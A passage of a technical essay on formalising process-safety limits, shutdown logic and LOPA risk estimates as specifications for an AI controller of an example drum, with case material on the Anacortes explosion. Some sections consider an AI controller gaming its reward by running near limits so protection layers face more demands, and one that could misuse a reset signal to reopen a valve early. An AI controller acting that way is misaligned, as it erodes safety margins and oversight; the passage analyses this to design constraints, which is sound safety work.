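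API sorts the limits into three classes. The examples below come from CEP (2020), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

| Class | Beyond the limit | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Damage is rapid | Acid at the top of a crude oil distillation tower | Operator acts immediately, following a predetermined plan |
| Standard | Damage builds up over a longer period | More sulphur in the crude oil, which speeds up corrosion above 260 °C | Staff usually have time to plan a correction |
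| Informational | Problems may develop later | Nitrogen in the feed, which can lead to corrosive salts | Specialists follow the trend |

In *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program*, Davis describes how a team of specialists in corrosion, materials, mechanical engineering and reliability sets the limits. The team identifies everything that could damage each piece of equipment, then ranks the risks by the likelihood and consequences of failure. It can take the consequences from the plant's hazard analysis. High risks lead to critical limits, medium risks to standard limits and low risks to informational ones. A limit's class reflects a judgement about one piece of equipment, so a translator shouldn't copy it to another plant just because the variable is the same.

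A critical limit can be treated like a safe operating limit, and Inter Pipeline equates the two in its slides. But "immediately" doesn't specify a time, so the translator has to ask the team how many minutes it meant before calculating a recoverable set.

An informational limit usually shouldn't restrict the controller, because operators may have no way to change the variable, such as the nitrogen in the feed. The limit is more useful as a check on an assumption in the world model. If nitrogen rises above the expected range, the model's corrosion rate may be too low, and specialists should review it.

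Some variables come from laboratory samples, which according to CEP may arrive only once a week. A controller can't keep acidity within a limit minute by minute if it receives only one measurement a week. Repeating the V-1 calculation with a week in place of 5 minutes might leave no safe range. It may be more practical to constrain something the controller can measure and adjust continuously. For acid in the distillation tower, this could be the flow of neutralising chemical, which CEP suggests operators check and increase when the acidity gets too high.

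The details needed to turn an operating limit into a constraint don't always exist. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, observes that companies often define integrity operating windows without setting up a full programme to manage them. Inter Pipeline says its own difficulties include agreeing on terminology and documenting the actions that would stop a deviation. Someone writing constraints from the table may therefore find a limit with no response specified.

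### Damage that adds up

For a standard limit, an obvious formula would be

G (F≤24h (x ≤ limit))

which requires the variable to return within its limit in 24 hours, a figure invented for this example. But a controller could spend 23 hours above the limit, drop below it for an hour and repeat this every day. Each excursion would satisfy the formula, while the equipment kept all the damage from the earlier ones. To prevent this, the specification needs an extra state variable that records the damage so far.

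Creep is a convenient example. Metal under load at high temperature slowly stretches and eventually ruptures. Engineers can estimate its rupture life, meaning how long it would last at a given temperature and load. The life-fraction rule adds up the share of that life used in each condition:

D = t₁/T₁ + t₂/T₂ + …

where t₁ is the time spent in the first condition, T₁ is the rupture life in that condition, and so on. The rule predicts rupture when D reaches 1.

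Suppose a furnace tube has a rupture life of 10,000 hours at one temperature and 100,000 hours at a lower one. Running it for 500 hours uses 5% of its life at the higher temperature and 0.5% at the lower one.

The owner can turn this into a budget. If the tube runs 8,000 hours a year and has to last ten years, it may use 10% of its life each year. A year spent entirely at the lower temperature uses 8%. The remaining 2% allows about 222 hours at the higher temperature, because each hour there costs nine times as much extra damage as an hour at the lower temperature costs in total. The constraint is

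D at the end of the year − D at the start ≤ 0.10

and at each step the controller adds the length of the step divided by the rupture life at the current temperature.

Changing the temperature cannot reduce D. Even at the lower temperature, the tube reaches D = 1 after 100,000 hours, about eleven and a half years of continuous operation. The controller could not keep D below 1 forever without shutting the furnace down, so the constraint has to apply only until the owner replaces the tube.

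Given a budget for excursions, an optimiser whose objective rewards higher temperatures will plan to use all 222 hours, possibly in January. The owner may therefore want to release the hours monthly and keep some for emergencies. A reserve is sensible in any case because the rule is approximate. It ignores the order in which the conditions occur, and metal can fail before D reaches 1.

If the thermometer shows the lower temperature while the tube is at the higher one, the controller records a loss of 0.5% after 500 hours when the tube has lost 5%. An error in D grows for as long as the furnace runs, so it can't be subtracted from a limit once, as the level error in V-1 can.

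### The Anacortes explosion

Even with perfect instruments, a controller depends on people to set the damage limit correctly. On 2 April 2010, a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. Hydrogen and naphtha escaped at more than 500 °F (260 °C) and ignited, killing seven workers. The CSB concluded that high temperature hydrogen attack had severely weakened the exchanger. In this process, hydrogen atoms enter hot steel and react with its carbon to form methane. The methane can't escape, so its pressure opens tiny fissures that join into cracks.

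The Nelson curve for carbon steel was supposed to mark the conditions in which this could happen. The CSB estimated that all the cracked parts of the exchanger had operated below the curve, where the industry considered operation safe. The coldest parts had operated as much as 120 °F (67 °C) below it.

Investigators estimated that figure with a computer model because the exchanger had no temperature instruments. The model relied on measurements taken elsewhere and on assumptions about how deposits had built up inside the exchanger. It covers only 2007 to 2010, although the exchanger had been in service for 38 years, so hotter operation in earlier decades may have caused some of the damage. But there is also evidence against the curve from outside Anacortes. CSB learned of at least eight other recent refinery incidents in which the same damage reportedly occurred below the curve, and its 2016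 safety alert cites 13 new failures listed in the latest edition of API's standard on hydrogen damage.

The curve's origins help explain the error. George Nelson drew the first version in 1949 from companies' experience, and nobody found the original data after his death. API later adjusted the curves using failures that companies voluntarily reported. Its reporting form asked for the average and maximum temperature but only one value for the hydrogen pressure, however much the pressure had varied. API warned in a 2008 technical report that engineers shouldn't expect a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, because the damage also depends on stress, heat treatment and time in service, which the two-variable curve leaves out.

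Accounting for years in service would not have been enough. CSB also tried a separate API method that does this, using the exchanger's design temperature and pressure and 38 years of operation, and the result was "low susceptibility". The design values didn't cover the full range of conditions in which the exchanger ran.

A controller that obeyed the Nelson curve would probably not have prevented the accident. With enough thermometers, it might have detected that the hottest section sometimes operated above the curve and lowered the temperature there. But that section had a stainless steel lining, and investigators found no hydrogen damage in it. The welds that cracked were already operating below the curve, so a verifier could have correctly proved that they met the specification.

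At the Anacortes refinery, nobody could have checked the constraint. The refinery's procedure required regular temperature records only for equipment within 25 °F or 25 psi of the curve, but staff couldn't tell which equipment was that close without measuring it. A 1996 hazard analysis had still listed temperature limits based on the curve as a safeguard. Anyone who translated that entry directly into a formal specification would have written a formula about a temperature that no instrument measured.

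Engineers still disagree about where the boundary belongs. CSB recommended banning carbon steel wherever the temperature exceeds 400 °F (204 °C) and the partial pressure of hydrogen exceeds 50 psi. API instead published a lower curve in 2016 for carbon steel that was not heat-treated after welding. According to CSB's alert, the new curve still allows some of the conditions that damaged the Tesoro exchanger. An incident summary from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends staying more than 50 °F and 50 psi below the new curve. These are three different constraints for the same steel, so a specification should record which one it uses and the evidence for it.

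Washington State responded with a broader requirement that took effect on 27 December 2024, under which refineries must regularly review processes likely to damage their equipment (AIHA, 2024). The CSB prefers replacing the vulnerable steel with alloys that resist hydrogen attack under normal refinery conditions. The controller would then no longer need a temperature limit for this kind of damage.

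## Can shutdown logic and its requirements be checked by machine?

Shutdown logic is easier to formalise than a hazard study or a table of operating limits, because it already consists of yes-or-no conditions that lead to fixed actions. Researchers have been checking it by machine since the early 1990s, by comparing the program that runs in the safety instrumented system with a statement of what that program must do.

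### The safety requirements specification

The statement comes from the safety requirements specification. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, sets out what that specification must contain. The first edition, IEC (2003), listed 27 items. The current edition was published in 2016 and amended in 2017, and it is still the edition included in IEC (2026), the latest pack of the whole series.

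The trip point, safe state, response time and reset rules go straight into V-1's trip formula. Other items, such as the SIL, the test interval and the highest acceptable rate of false trips, concern reliability, so they need probabilities.

The specification must also define what counts as a successful action, for example whether a valve has to shut tightly. This definition belongs in the world model. If V-1's closed inlet valve still passes 1% of the full flow, the trip formula holds, but with the outlet shut the level would rise 6 cm an hour, taking the drum from 4.2 m to its 4.5 m limit in five hours.

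Two of the items concern dangerous combinations. One covers process states that are safe individually but not together, such as several vessels venting to the same flare at once. The other covers combinations of the safety system's own outputs. Both translate easily into formulas of the form G ¬(a ∧ b), but someone who translates the trips one at a time will miss them.

The current edition requires each trip to reach the safe state within the "process safety time", according to a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. This is roughly how long the process takes to become dangerous if the trip does nothing. The level in V-1 takes five minutes to rise from 4.0 m to 4.5 m, or four if the instrument reads 0.1 m low, so a valve that closes in one minute is fast enough.

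In another episode, Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis and a long-standing member of the US committee on the standard, argues that most of these specifications are badly written. The current edition of the standard lists about 30 items, and some companies turn them into a questionnaire that they fill in for each trip. One valve may serve ten trips, so its details are entered ten times and soon become inconsistent, often before the plant has started up. Marszal recommends dividing the specification into general requirements, a data sheet for each device, and a cause-and-effect matrix for the logic. This would also help a translator, who would otherwise have to guess which of two closing times for a valve is right.

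### Reading the matrix

Process engineers and operators often find logic diagrams too complex, so many plants use a grid instead. IEC 62881, *Cause and effect matrix* (2018), standardises the format. An effect can be an automatic action, a task for an operator, or just a message.

Suppose the owner of V-1 adds two causes to its single existing row. A low-low level, below the normal range, stops the outlet pump before it runs dry, and a manual shutdown button stops everything.

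| Cause | Close inlet valve | Stop outlet pump |
|---|---|---|
| High-high level (HH): reading of 4.0 m or more | X | |
| Low-low level (LL) | | X |
| Manual shutdown (MS) | X | X |

An engineer reads across a row to see what a cause does, and down a column to see what can bring about an effect. Any one of the marked causes is enough. Each column therefore becomes one line of logic, where ∨ means "or":

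close inlet = HH ∨ MS

stop pump = LL ∨ MS

The formula G (HH ∨ MS → close inlet) expresses only half of the first line. A program that keeps the inlet closed permanently would satisfy it, but the plant would never produce anything. The reverse formula, G (close inlet → HH ∨ MS), rules out trips without a cause.

The second row of the matrix can trigger the first. When a low-low level stops the pump, the inlet stays open and no liquid leaves the drum, which is how the HAZOP row for "more level" begins. If nobody restarts the pump and the ordinary controls don't reduce the inflow, the level climbs to 4.0 m. IEC requires the specification to list the assumed sources of demand on each trip, so the list for the first row's trip should include the low-low level trip.

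Kenexis points out that the marks in the matrix don't correspond one to one with the list of safety functions, because some effects are there for convenience rather than safety. Stopping V-1's pump on a manual shutdown may be one of these, so the translator has to ask whether it is a safety requirement.

### What the grid leaves out

The two lines above are only the start of a program, because IEC 62881 does not cover converting a matrix into controller code and a matrix is not normally designed to describe sequences.

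*Voting.* Suppose V-1 has three level instruments, and A, B and C mean that the first, second and third read 4.0 m or more. Engineers often require two out of three to agree:

HH = (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C)

A single faulty instrument then cannot cause or prevent a trip. The other two will both read at least 4.0 m by the time the true level is 4.1 m, so the earlier proof that the drum level stops at or below 4.2 m still holds if one instrument fails.

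Programmers often make shutdown logic wait until the trip condition has lasted for some time, because electrical interference or a reading that flickers around the trip point can set off a needless trip. This delay reduces the safety margin. In V-1, each minute of delay adds 0.1 m to the final level, so a three-minute delay would raise that level from 4.2 m to exactly 4.5 m.

*Latching and reset.* IEC requires the system to stay in the safe state until someone resets it, unless the specification says otherwise. The program needs a memory for this. Let T mean that the inlet trip is active and R that someone is pressing the reset button. Each time the program runs, it calculates

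new T = HH ∨ MS ∨ (T ∧ ¬R)

The position of the brackets matters because a jammed reset button would disable the trip completely with (HH ∨ MS ∨ T) ∧ ¬R, but only the latch with the correct version. If the program responds only to the moment when someone presses the button, the latch keeps working too.

The AI controller must not be able to send the reset signal. If it could, it might reopen the valve too soon without breaking the rule that the valve stays closed until a reset.

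If maintenance staff can bypass the high-high trip, the program uses HH ∧ ¬Y in place of HH, where Y means that the bypass is on. The requirement must likewise change to G (HH ∧ ¬Y → close inlet), which doesn't require the level trip to close the inlet during a bypass. IEC requires the specification to describe how staff clear a bypass, and suggests an alarm that stays on while the bypass is active.

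Unless the specification says otherwise, the manual shutdown button has to work independently of the logic solver, the computer that runs the program. No analysis of the program can check this requirement, because it depends on the wiring.

### Finding a missing latch

Suppose a programmer copies the matrix literally and writes new T = HH ∨ MS, with no latch. An engineer wants to check the program against the requirement

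G (T ∧ X ¬R → X T)

where X again means "at the next step". In words: if the trip is active and nobody is pressing reset at the next step, the trip is still active then.

A safety controller runs its program in a loop. It reads the inputs, evaluates the logic, sets the outputs and starts again. The model checker treats each pass as one step. It begins with everything off and tries all eight combinations of HH, MS and R, then all eight again from every state it has reached, until no new states appear. Without the latch, it soon finds a sequence that breaks the requirement:

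| Step | HH | MS | Reset pressed | Inlet trip active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | no | no |
| 1 | on | off | no | yes |
| 2 | off | off | no | no |

The model checker returns this sequence as its counterexample, and an engineer can see from it that the trip cleared itself at step 2. The same fault could easily occur in V-1, where a true level of 4.0 m might read 4.0 m on one pass and 3.9 m on the next.

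Without the latch, the inlet valve would keep reopening while the outlet was still shut, and the level would hover near the trip point until someone noticed or the valve stuck. This would not overfill the drum by itself, because any true level above 4.1 m reads as more than 4.0 m and closes the valve again. A test engineer who only raised the simulated level and checked that the valve closed would have missed the fault.

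With the latch restored, the model checker checks both values of T with each of the eight combinations of inputs. All 16 cases satisfy the requirement, and since there are no other cases, this proves that the logic meets it.

A model checker can return counterexamples that can't happen in the plant. Suppose the engineer checks whether the inlet can be closed and the pump stopped at the same time without a manual shutdown. The model checker may return a step at which HH and LL are both on, which is impossible with a single working instrument. If the engineer excludes that case, and the pump trip also has a latch, the next counterexample will be one that can happen, in which a low level stops the pump, the drum fills, and the high level closes the inlet. Whether this is a fault depends on what the owner wanted.

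### Checks on industrial systems

Early demonstrations in chemical engineering were about the size of the V-1 example. In *Automatic verification of sequential control systems using temporal logic*, Moon, Powers and colleagues (1992) took a method that others had used on computer chips and applied it to a simple combustion system and an alarm acknowledgement system. The user supplied a model of the process and its software, along with questions in temporal logic.

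Larger systems are difficult to check because each on-off variable doubles the number of possible states. *Formal Verification and Dynamic Validation of Logic-based Control Systems* (Park, 1997), an MIT doctoral thesis, avoids listing the states by testing whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. Park applied this method to three industrial burner management systems and verified a problem with potentially 5.7 × 10¹³² states, the number that 441 on-off variables can produce. The thesis also lists possible implementation errors in one of the three systems, a sequence at a plant that makes MDI, a raw material for polyurethane.

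Park's method may reject a correct program because it checks individual steps without checking whether the system can ever reach the state in which a step begins. *Application of Formal Verification and Falsification to Large-Scale Chemical Plant Automation Systems*, by Rawlings, Wassick and Ydstie, gives the example of a batch process with two recipes. If an operator could select both at once, the plant would end up in two operating modes. The program never allows this, but a check that starts from an arbitrary state can't rule it out.

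Rawlings and colleagues tested their approach on two control systems from the Dow Chemical Company, which helped fund the work. One ran a batch wash tank and had 236 on-off variables, and the other ran a batch reactor and had 752. Both were general automation systems rather than dedicated safety systems. They had only 5 and 8 ordinary control loops, respectively, so most of the complexity was in the logic.

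To make the problem manageable, the software reduced each model to the variables closest to the one being examined and let everything further away take any value at any time. In V-1, this would mean replacing the three instruments and their voting with a single signal that can switch on or off at any time. If the latch works for every possible signal, it works for the real one. But if the check fails, the cause may be a signal that the instruments could never produce, so the result is only "unknown".

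The tests needed no knowledge of the chemistry. They looked for variables that could get stuck at one value forever and for logic that had no effect. In the largest practical models, with up to about 150 variables, the analysis took an average of 44 seconds per variable for the wash tank (about three hours in total) and 56 seconds for the reactor (about twelve hours). It found 15 stuck variables and 44 cases of logic without effect in the wash tank, and 10 stuck variables and 50 such cases in the reactor.

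None of these turned out to be an error. Programmers had deliberately fixed at least 15 of the stuck variables at "true" or "false". The test for logic that has no effect gave a definite result for only 46 of the wash tank's variables and 54 of the reactor's. The study shows that the method can handle programs of industrial size, but it is weak evidence that the method finds faults in them.

Rawlings and colleagues illustrate a fault with a small invented reactor that heats, reacts, cools and resets. The condition for leaving the cooling stage includes a signal that the program sets only during the reaction stage, so the reactor can never reset after its first batch. Every stage is reachable when the program starts, so a simpler test that checked only whether each stage could ever occur would have missed the fault.

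Nuclear power has the longest record of routine machine checking. VTT, the Finnish research centre whose requirement templates appeared earlier, has checked control logic for Finland's nuclear industry since 2008, including the protection system of the Olkiluoto 3 reactor. *User-friendly formal specification languages* (Pakonen, Pang and colleagues, 2016) collects 1,079 properties that two analysts wrote for four clients between 2014 and 2016. About 60% had the form G (p → q), which is one row of a cause-and-effect matrix, but 24% referred to specific earlier or later steps, which a matrix can't express. The form used above to find V-1's missing latch was the third most common, at 6%.

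One of the rarer forms is useful for latched trips. V-1's inlet stays closed after the level has fallen, so the formula against trips without a cause, G (close inlet → HH ∨ MS), is no longer true. VTT's analysts used an operator O, for "once", to look backwards:

G (close inlet → O (HH ∨ MS))

This says that the inlet closes only if a cause is present now or was present at some point in the past.

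Pakonen and colleagues report the properties but not the number of faults they uncovered. They also mention a weakness in the proofs, which rely on the analysts' own models of the ready-made code blocks in the nuclear systems because the vendors keep the blocks' contents secret. If a vendor's timer behaves differently from VTT's model of it, the proof doesn't apply to the program in the plant.

In VTT's experience, writing the properties takes more skill than building the model. Software can already do much of the modelling. Rawlings and colleagues released a free tool that converts controller programs into models, and they cite similar work at CERN. For writing properties, *Towards Industrial Formal Specification of Programmable Safety Systems* (Ljungkrantz, Åkesson and colleagues, 2012) presents a step-by-step procedure that control engineers can use to write formal specifications for the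 components of safety programs. Programmers use the same component many times, so its specification is worth more effort than one for a single trip.

Standards may soon give companies more reason to do this. The next edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard that IEC 61511 builds on, will clarify the requirements for formal methods in every phase of software development, according to IEC's summary of the changes. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, as stated on its *Standards Development* page.

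### When the specification is wrong

A model checker can prove that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. If someone types 4.4 m instead of 4.0 m into V-1's matrix and the programmer copies it, every check in this section will pass. An engineer can also have the right requirement in mind but write a formula that doesn't express it. *A Study on User-Friendly Formal Specification Languages for Requirements Formalization* (Pang, Pakonen and colleagues, 2016) warns that such a mistake invalidates the result without the user knowing.

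Wrong specifications seem to be common. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the shares by primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
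| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Checking a program against its specification mainly addresses errors in design and implementation, which account for about five of the 34 incidents, while inadequate specification accounts for about 15. Repeating the check after each modification might have prevented some of the roughly seven incidents that followed changes.

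These figures are only a rough guide. The sample is small, and the incidents include crushed limbs and a microwave injury as well as gas releases, so they don't represent process plants in particular. The figures are also old. According to the web page for HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the analysis is unchanged since the first edition in 1995, although HSE considers its lessons still valid.

Formal methods can catch some specification errors if the model includes the process as well as the program. With a trip point of 4.4 m, V-1's true level could be 4.5 m when the trip activates and 4.6 m by the time the valve has closed, so a check against the drum's limit, G (L ≤ 4.5), would fail. This check takes one line of arithmetic for V-1, but Rawlings and colleagues note that detailed process models of real plants are hard to obtain and analyse. They add that for most systems combining logic with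 continuous physics, no general procedure can decide which states are reachable. Park faced the same problem and relied on simulation, which covers only the cases that someone thinks to run.

The process model also has to include whatever can go wrong. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a plant's firefighting water supply, which had a low-pressure alarm to warn staff to switch to another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe stayed high, so the alarm never sounded. The alarm met its specification to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available. A model checker would have found this problem only if someone had thought to include trapped pressure in the model.

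## Can risk estimates become probabilistic specifications?

The proof that V-1 stays below 4.5 m assumes that the trip works, but any trip can fail. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often the drum will overfill because of equipment failures and missed alarms. LOPA compares this frequency with a target, so the estimate looks easy to turn into a specification.

### A LOPA for V-1

Suppose, using round figures, that a control fault that would overfill the drum occurs 0.1 times a year, which is about the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets a company claim for an ordinary control system. The alarm and the operator who answers it fail 1 time in 10, a typical value according to Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*. The trip fails 1 time in 100. The analyst multiplies the three:

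0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overfills a year

The estimated overfill frequency is 0.0001 a year, or one overfill in 10,000 years. If the company's target is also 0.0001 a year, the analyst records that V-1 needs no more protection.

Probabilistic temporal logic can express the target. It bounds the probability of a formula instead of requiring the formula to hold without exception:

P ≤ 0.0001 [F≤1yr (L > 4.5)]

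The formula means that the probability of the level passing 4.5 m at some point in the next year is at most 0.0001. LOPA produces a frequency rather than a probability, but for events this rare the two are almost equal over a year. Over 20 years the same frequency gives a probability of about 0.002, so the formula must include a time limit.

The formula covers every way the drum can overfill, but the calculation covers only one. V-1's HAZOP row lists a stopped pump as a cause. If the pump also stops once in ten years and the same two layers protect against it, that scenario adds another 0.0001. Each scenario meets the target by itself, but the total for the drum is twice the target.

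### Testing the target with a Markov model

To check the formula, a model checker needs a model of how failures arise over time. Engineers often use a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of states joined by transitions that happen at random. In *Controller Dependability Analysis by Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker explain that each transition has a rate r, and its delay is at most t with probability 1 − e^(−rt).

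Suppose V-1's trip fails 0.02 times a year without anyone noticing, and technicians find the failure at a yearly proof test. A failure then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time. This matches the 1 in 100 in the LOPA. A simple model of the drum needs only three states and two transitions:

| From | To | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trip working | Trip failed, nobody knows | 0.02 |
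| Trip failed, nobody knows | Overfill | 0.01 (a control fault, 0.1, that the operator misses 1 time in 10) |

The model leaves out control faults that happen while the trip works, because the trip stops them.

In the model checker PRISM, the query `P<=0.0001 [ F<=1 "overfill" ]` returns true if the probability of an overfill within a year is at most 0.0001, and false otherwise. PRISM's *The P operator* explains that writing `P=?` instead returns the probability itself. If the year starts just after a proof test, the probability is 0.000099, so V-1 passes by 1%. If it starts with a trip that has already failed unnoticed, the probability is about 0.01, a hundred times the target. The specification therefore has to state the condition of the trip at the start of the year.

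In the model, the risk also rises between tests. Just before a test, the trip has a 2% chance of having failed, twice the average. If the company skips a test, the probability of an overfill in the second year is about 0.0003, three times the target.

Proof tests are awkward to model because they happen on fixed dates, while transitions in a Markov chain happen at random times. If an engineer models the yearly test as a random event that occurs once a year on average, hidden failures last an average of a year instead of six months, and the long-run risk doubles. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) describes a better method, the multi-phase Markov model. This method runs the chain until the test date, moves the probability of each failure that the test reveals into a repair state, and starts the next phase from the resulting probabilities.

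In Brissaud and Oliveira's examples, repairs take 12 or 24 hours on average, which matters little next to six months of hidden failure. Imperfect tests matter more, and Brissaud and Oliveira assume that a proof test finds only 70% or 90% of the failures that the equipment's self-diagnosis misses. If V-1's test finds 90%, the failures it misses accumulate, and by the tenth year the trip is unavailable nearly 3% of the time.

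Larger models can show trade-offs that LOPA can't. PRISM's *Embedded Control System* describes a controller, like one a gas boiler might have, with three sensors, two actuators and three processors. The model has 2,633 states when the controller tolerates two missed cycles before it shuts down. Tolerating two missed cycles instead of one lengthens the average time in normal operation from 14.3 to 17.7 days, but it also raises the time spent running with an undetected or temporary fault from 0.24 to 0.29 hours.

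In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) write that very low probabilities and large numbers of components can make such checks computationally demanding. They list assessing safety integrity levels as one of the method's uses.

### Translations from fault trees and bow-ties

Some of this modelling is already automatic for companies that have a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Basic fault trees ignore the order of events, but order matters in V-1 because a trip that fails the day after a control fault has already acted on that fault. Dynamic fault trees include the order, and a model checker called Storm converts them into Markov models. If the full model is too large, Storm can build part of it and calculate safe lower and upper bounds, as *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains. *Safety Analysis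 for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) covers the whole process for cars, from the fault tree to a Markov chain to a query for each safety measure.

Researchers have also formalised LOPA itself. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) writes it as an equation for the expected number of accidents in a given period, which must not exceed a target. The equation includes security failures as well as equipment failures. Wen combines LOPA with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events whose probabilities depend on one another. Neither method produces a temporal logic formula, so an engineer would still have to build V-1's Markov model by hand or from a fault tree.

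A bow-tie diagram puts the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the paths between them. *ReSonAte* (2021) defines these diagrams formally and lets the event rates and barrier probabilities depend on current conditions, in order to estimate risk while an autonomous system is running.

### What the multiplication hides

LOPA takes the frequency of control faults as given. Suppose an AI controller earns a reward for storing liquid, so it keeps V-1 at 2.5 m, the top of the normal range. Disturbances that the drum used to absorb now set off the alarm, and the protection layers face ten times as many demands, meaning occasions on which they have to act. The expected frequency becomes

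1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overfills a year

or one in 1,000 years. The controller has kept within its operating limits and the trip is as reliable as before, but overfills are ten times as frequent.

An engineer who doesn't know how the AI will behave can replace the Markov chain with a Markov decision process, in which the controller's actions are choices instead of random events. PRISM then checks the bound for every possible policy. The worst policy for V-1 would cause demands constantly, and the drum would overfill soon after the trip failed. This gives a probability of about 0.02 in a year, 200 times the target. To rule out such policies, the specification needs a separate limit on demands, such as

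P ≤ 0.1 [F≤1yr (control-caused demand)]

This limit is also easier to test than the original target, because simulations and plant data contain far more demands than overfills.

The second factor in the calculation depends on who answers the alarm. If the AI caused the level to rise by misjudging the flow, it may misjudge the alarm for the same reason. The alarm is then no longer an independent layer, and its factor of 10 no longer applies. With the original 0.1 control faults a year, the result is again 0.001 overfills a year. If there are also ten times as many faults, the result is 0.01, or one overfill a century. A human operator who checks the level without relying on the AI could restore some of the alarm's credit.

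*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes the same mistake in LOPA studies of fuel tanks. A company can't claim credit for a high-level alarm driven by the gauge whose failure started the trouble. The paper also advises caution when the same operator watches the tank fill and answers the supposedly independent alarm.

Such shared weaknesses lead to common-cause failures, in which one event disables several layers. If V-1's controller, alarm and trip shared one level instrument and it stuck at 2.0 m, the controller might keep filling the drum while the reading stayed too low to set off the alarm or the trip. If this happened once in 50 years, the drum could overfill once in 50 years, however small the product of the three layers' separate failure figures.

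Duplicating equipment reduces risk less than you would expect from multiplying the failure probabilities. For two trips that each fail 1 time in 100, multiplying gives a joint failure 1 time in 10,000. If 5% of failures affect both trips, common causes alone make both fail 5 times in 10,000. Brissaud and Oliveira use 5% and 10% as the shared fraction of hidden failures. They also warn against multiplying averages. If technicians test both trips on the same day, both are most likely to be in a failed state just before the next test, which raises the average for independent failures from 1 to about 1.3 in 10,000.

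The multiplication also assumes low-demand operation, in which a safety function has to act at most once a year. Brissaud and Oliveira write that, in practice, demands commonly come between 10 and 10,000 years apart. An AI that caused one control fault a year and also answered the alarm would put V-1's trip at that once-a-year limit.

LOPA's arithmetic overestimates the risk when demands are frequent. If the trip had to act every day, LOPA would predict 365 × 0.01, or 3.65 overfills a year. But the trip fails only 0.02 times a year, and the next day's demand would expose each failure, so the drum would overfill about once in 50 years. Engineers therefore use the rate of dangerous failures in high-demand operation, where yearly proof tests come too late to catch a failure before the next demand.

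### How reliable are the numbers?

The calculation method seems to affect a reliability estimate less than the data does. Brissaud and Oliveira calculated the reliability of six configurations using fault trees, Markov models, simulated histories and approximate equations, and all four methods gave very similar results. But they used the same failure rates each time, and analysts often disagree about those rates.

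In December 2005, a petrol tank overfilled at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The fuel industry later submitted LOPA studies of its own tanks to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the studies, seven of them in detail. Most contained inappropriate or very uncertain data. None explained how the analysts had looked for starting causes, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether any were missing.

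The total frequency of starting causes ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year, a factor of about 50,000. Some of this spread may be real because the sites were different, but the analysts also used different methods. Company A estimated how often a ship would bring too much ethanol by multiplying 14 deliveries a year by 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1 for three errors or failed checks, which gives about once in 700,000 years. Company B analysed its operators' tasks and estimated that they would miscalculate the free space in a tank about nine times a year. The reviewers thought Company A's method made the frequencies too low, because the steps might not be independent.

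Some studies counted safeguards that they shouldn't have. Company B put the chance of nobody detecting an overflow at 0.019, relying on two detectors that it might install. Without them, the reviewers would accept no figure below 0.75, about 40 times as high. Company G divided its risk estimate by ten to account for staff training, fire alarms and emergency procedures, but the reviewers accepted none of these. Only one study tested how sensitive its conclusions were to its assumptions, and it varied a single figure.

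Chambers and colleagues worked only from the companies' documents and warn that some of their own comments may be wrong. But a second review, after the industry had received new guidance, found similar problems. Chambers and Pearson report that some companies assumed one human error in 1,000 actions and called this a mid-range value, while HSE's specialists considered it very low. One engineer didn't know where the company's error figures came from, only that the company had always used them.

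*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002), by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, offers a cleaner comparison because it reports a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage site. The teams received the same documents and agreed on common assumptions, but their frequency estimates for the same accidents still differed greatly. The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on how to rank the accidents. That agreement is useful for deciding which hazards deserve attention, but not for verifying whether 0.000099 is low enough.

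### Intervals, sensitivity and budgets

One alternative is to give the model checker a range for each figure. If each of V-1's three figures could be half or twice its stated value, the overfill frequency could lie anywhere between 0.0000125 and 0.0008 a year. The upper end is eight times the target, so a company that wanted a guarantee over the whole range would need eight times as much protection.

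PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains how to enter such intervals for models that advance in discrete steps, such as one day at a time. PRISM then computes the minimum and maximum probabilities. Badings (2025) instead samples possible values of the uncertain parameters and provides statistical guarantees without assuming how those values are distributed.

The analyst still has to choose the intervals, and people tend to make them too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier reliability exercise in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

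Sensitivity analysis measures how far the result moves when one input changes. In the LOPA product, doubling any factor doubles the result, so it is more useful to know how large an error the design can tolerate. V-1 has no spare margin, so even a small increase in control faults would make it miss the target. With a trip that failed 1 time in 1,000, V-1 would still meet the target with ten times as many control faults, and the company could let the AI run closer to the limits.

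A company could also treat the frequencies as limits and check them during operation. Checking the overfill rate directly is impractical, because it would take about 30,000 years without an overfill to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 a year. Demands are more informative. If they average 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more in the same year is only about 0.5%, so a second one should prompt an investigation. A year with no demands is weak evidence that the controller meets the limit, since even a controller that averages one a year has a 37% chance of causing none.

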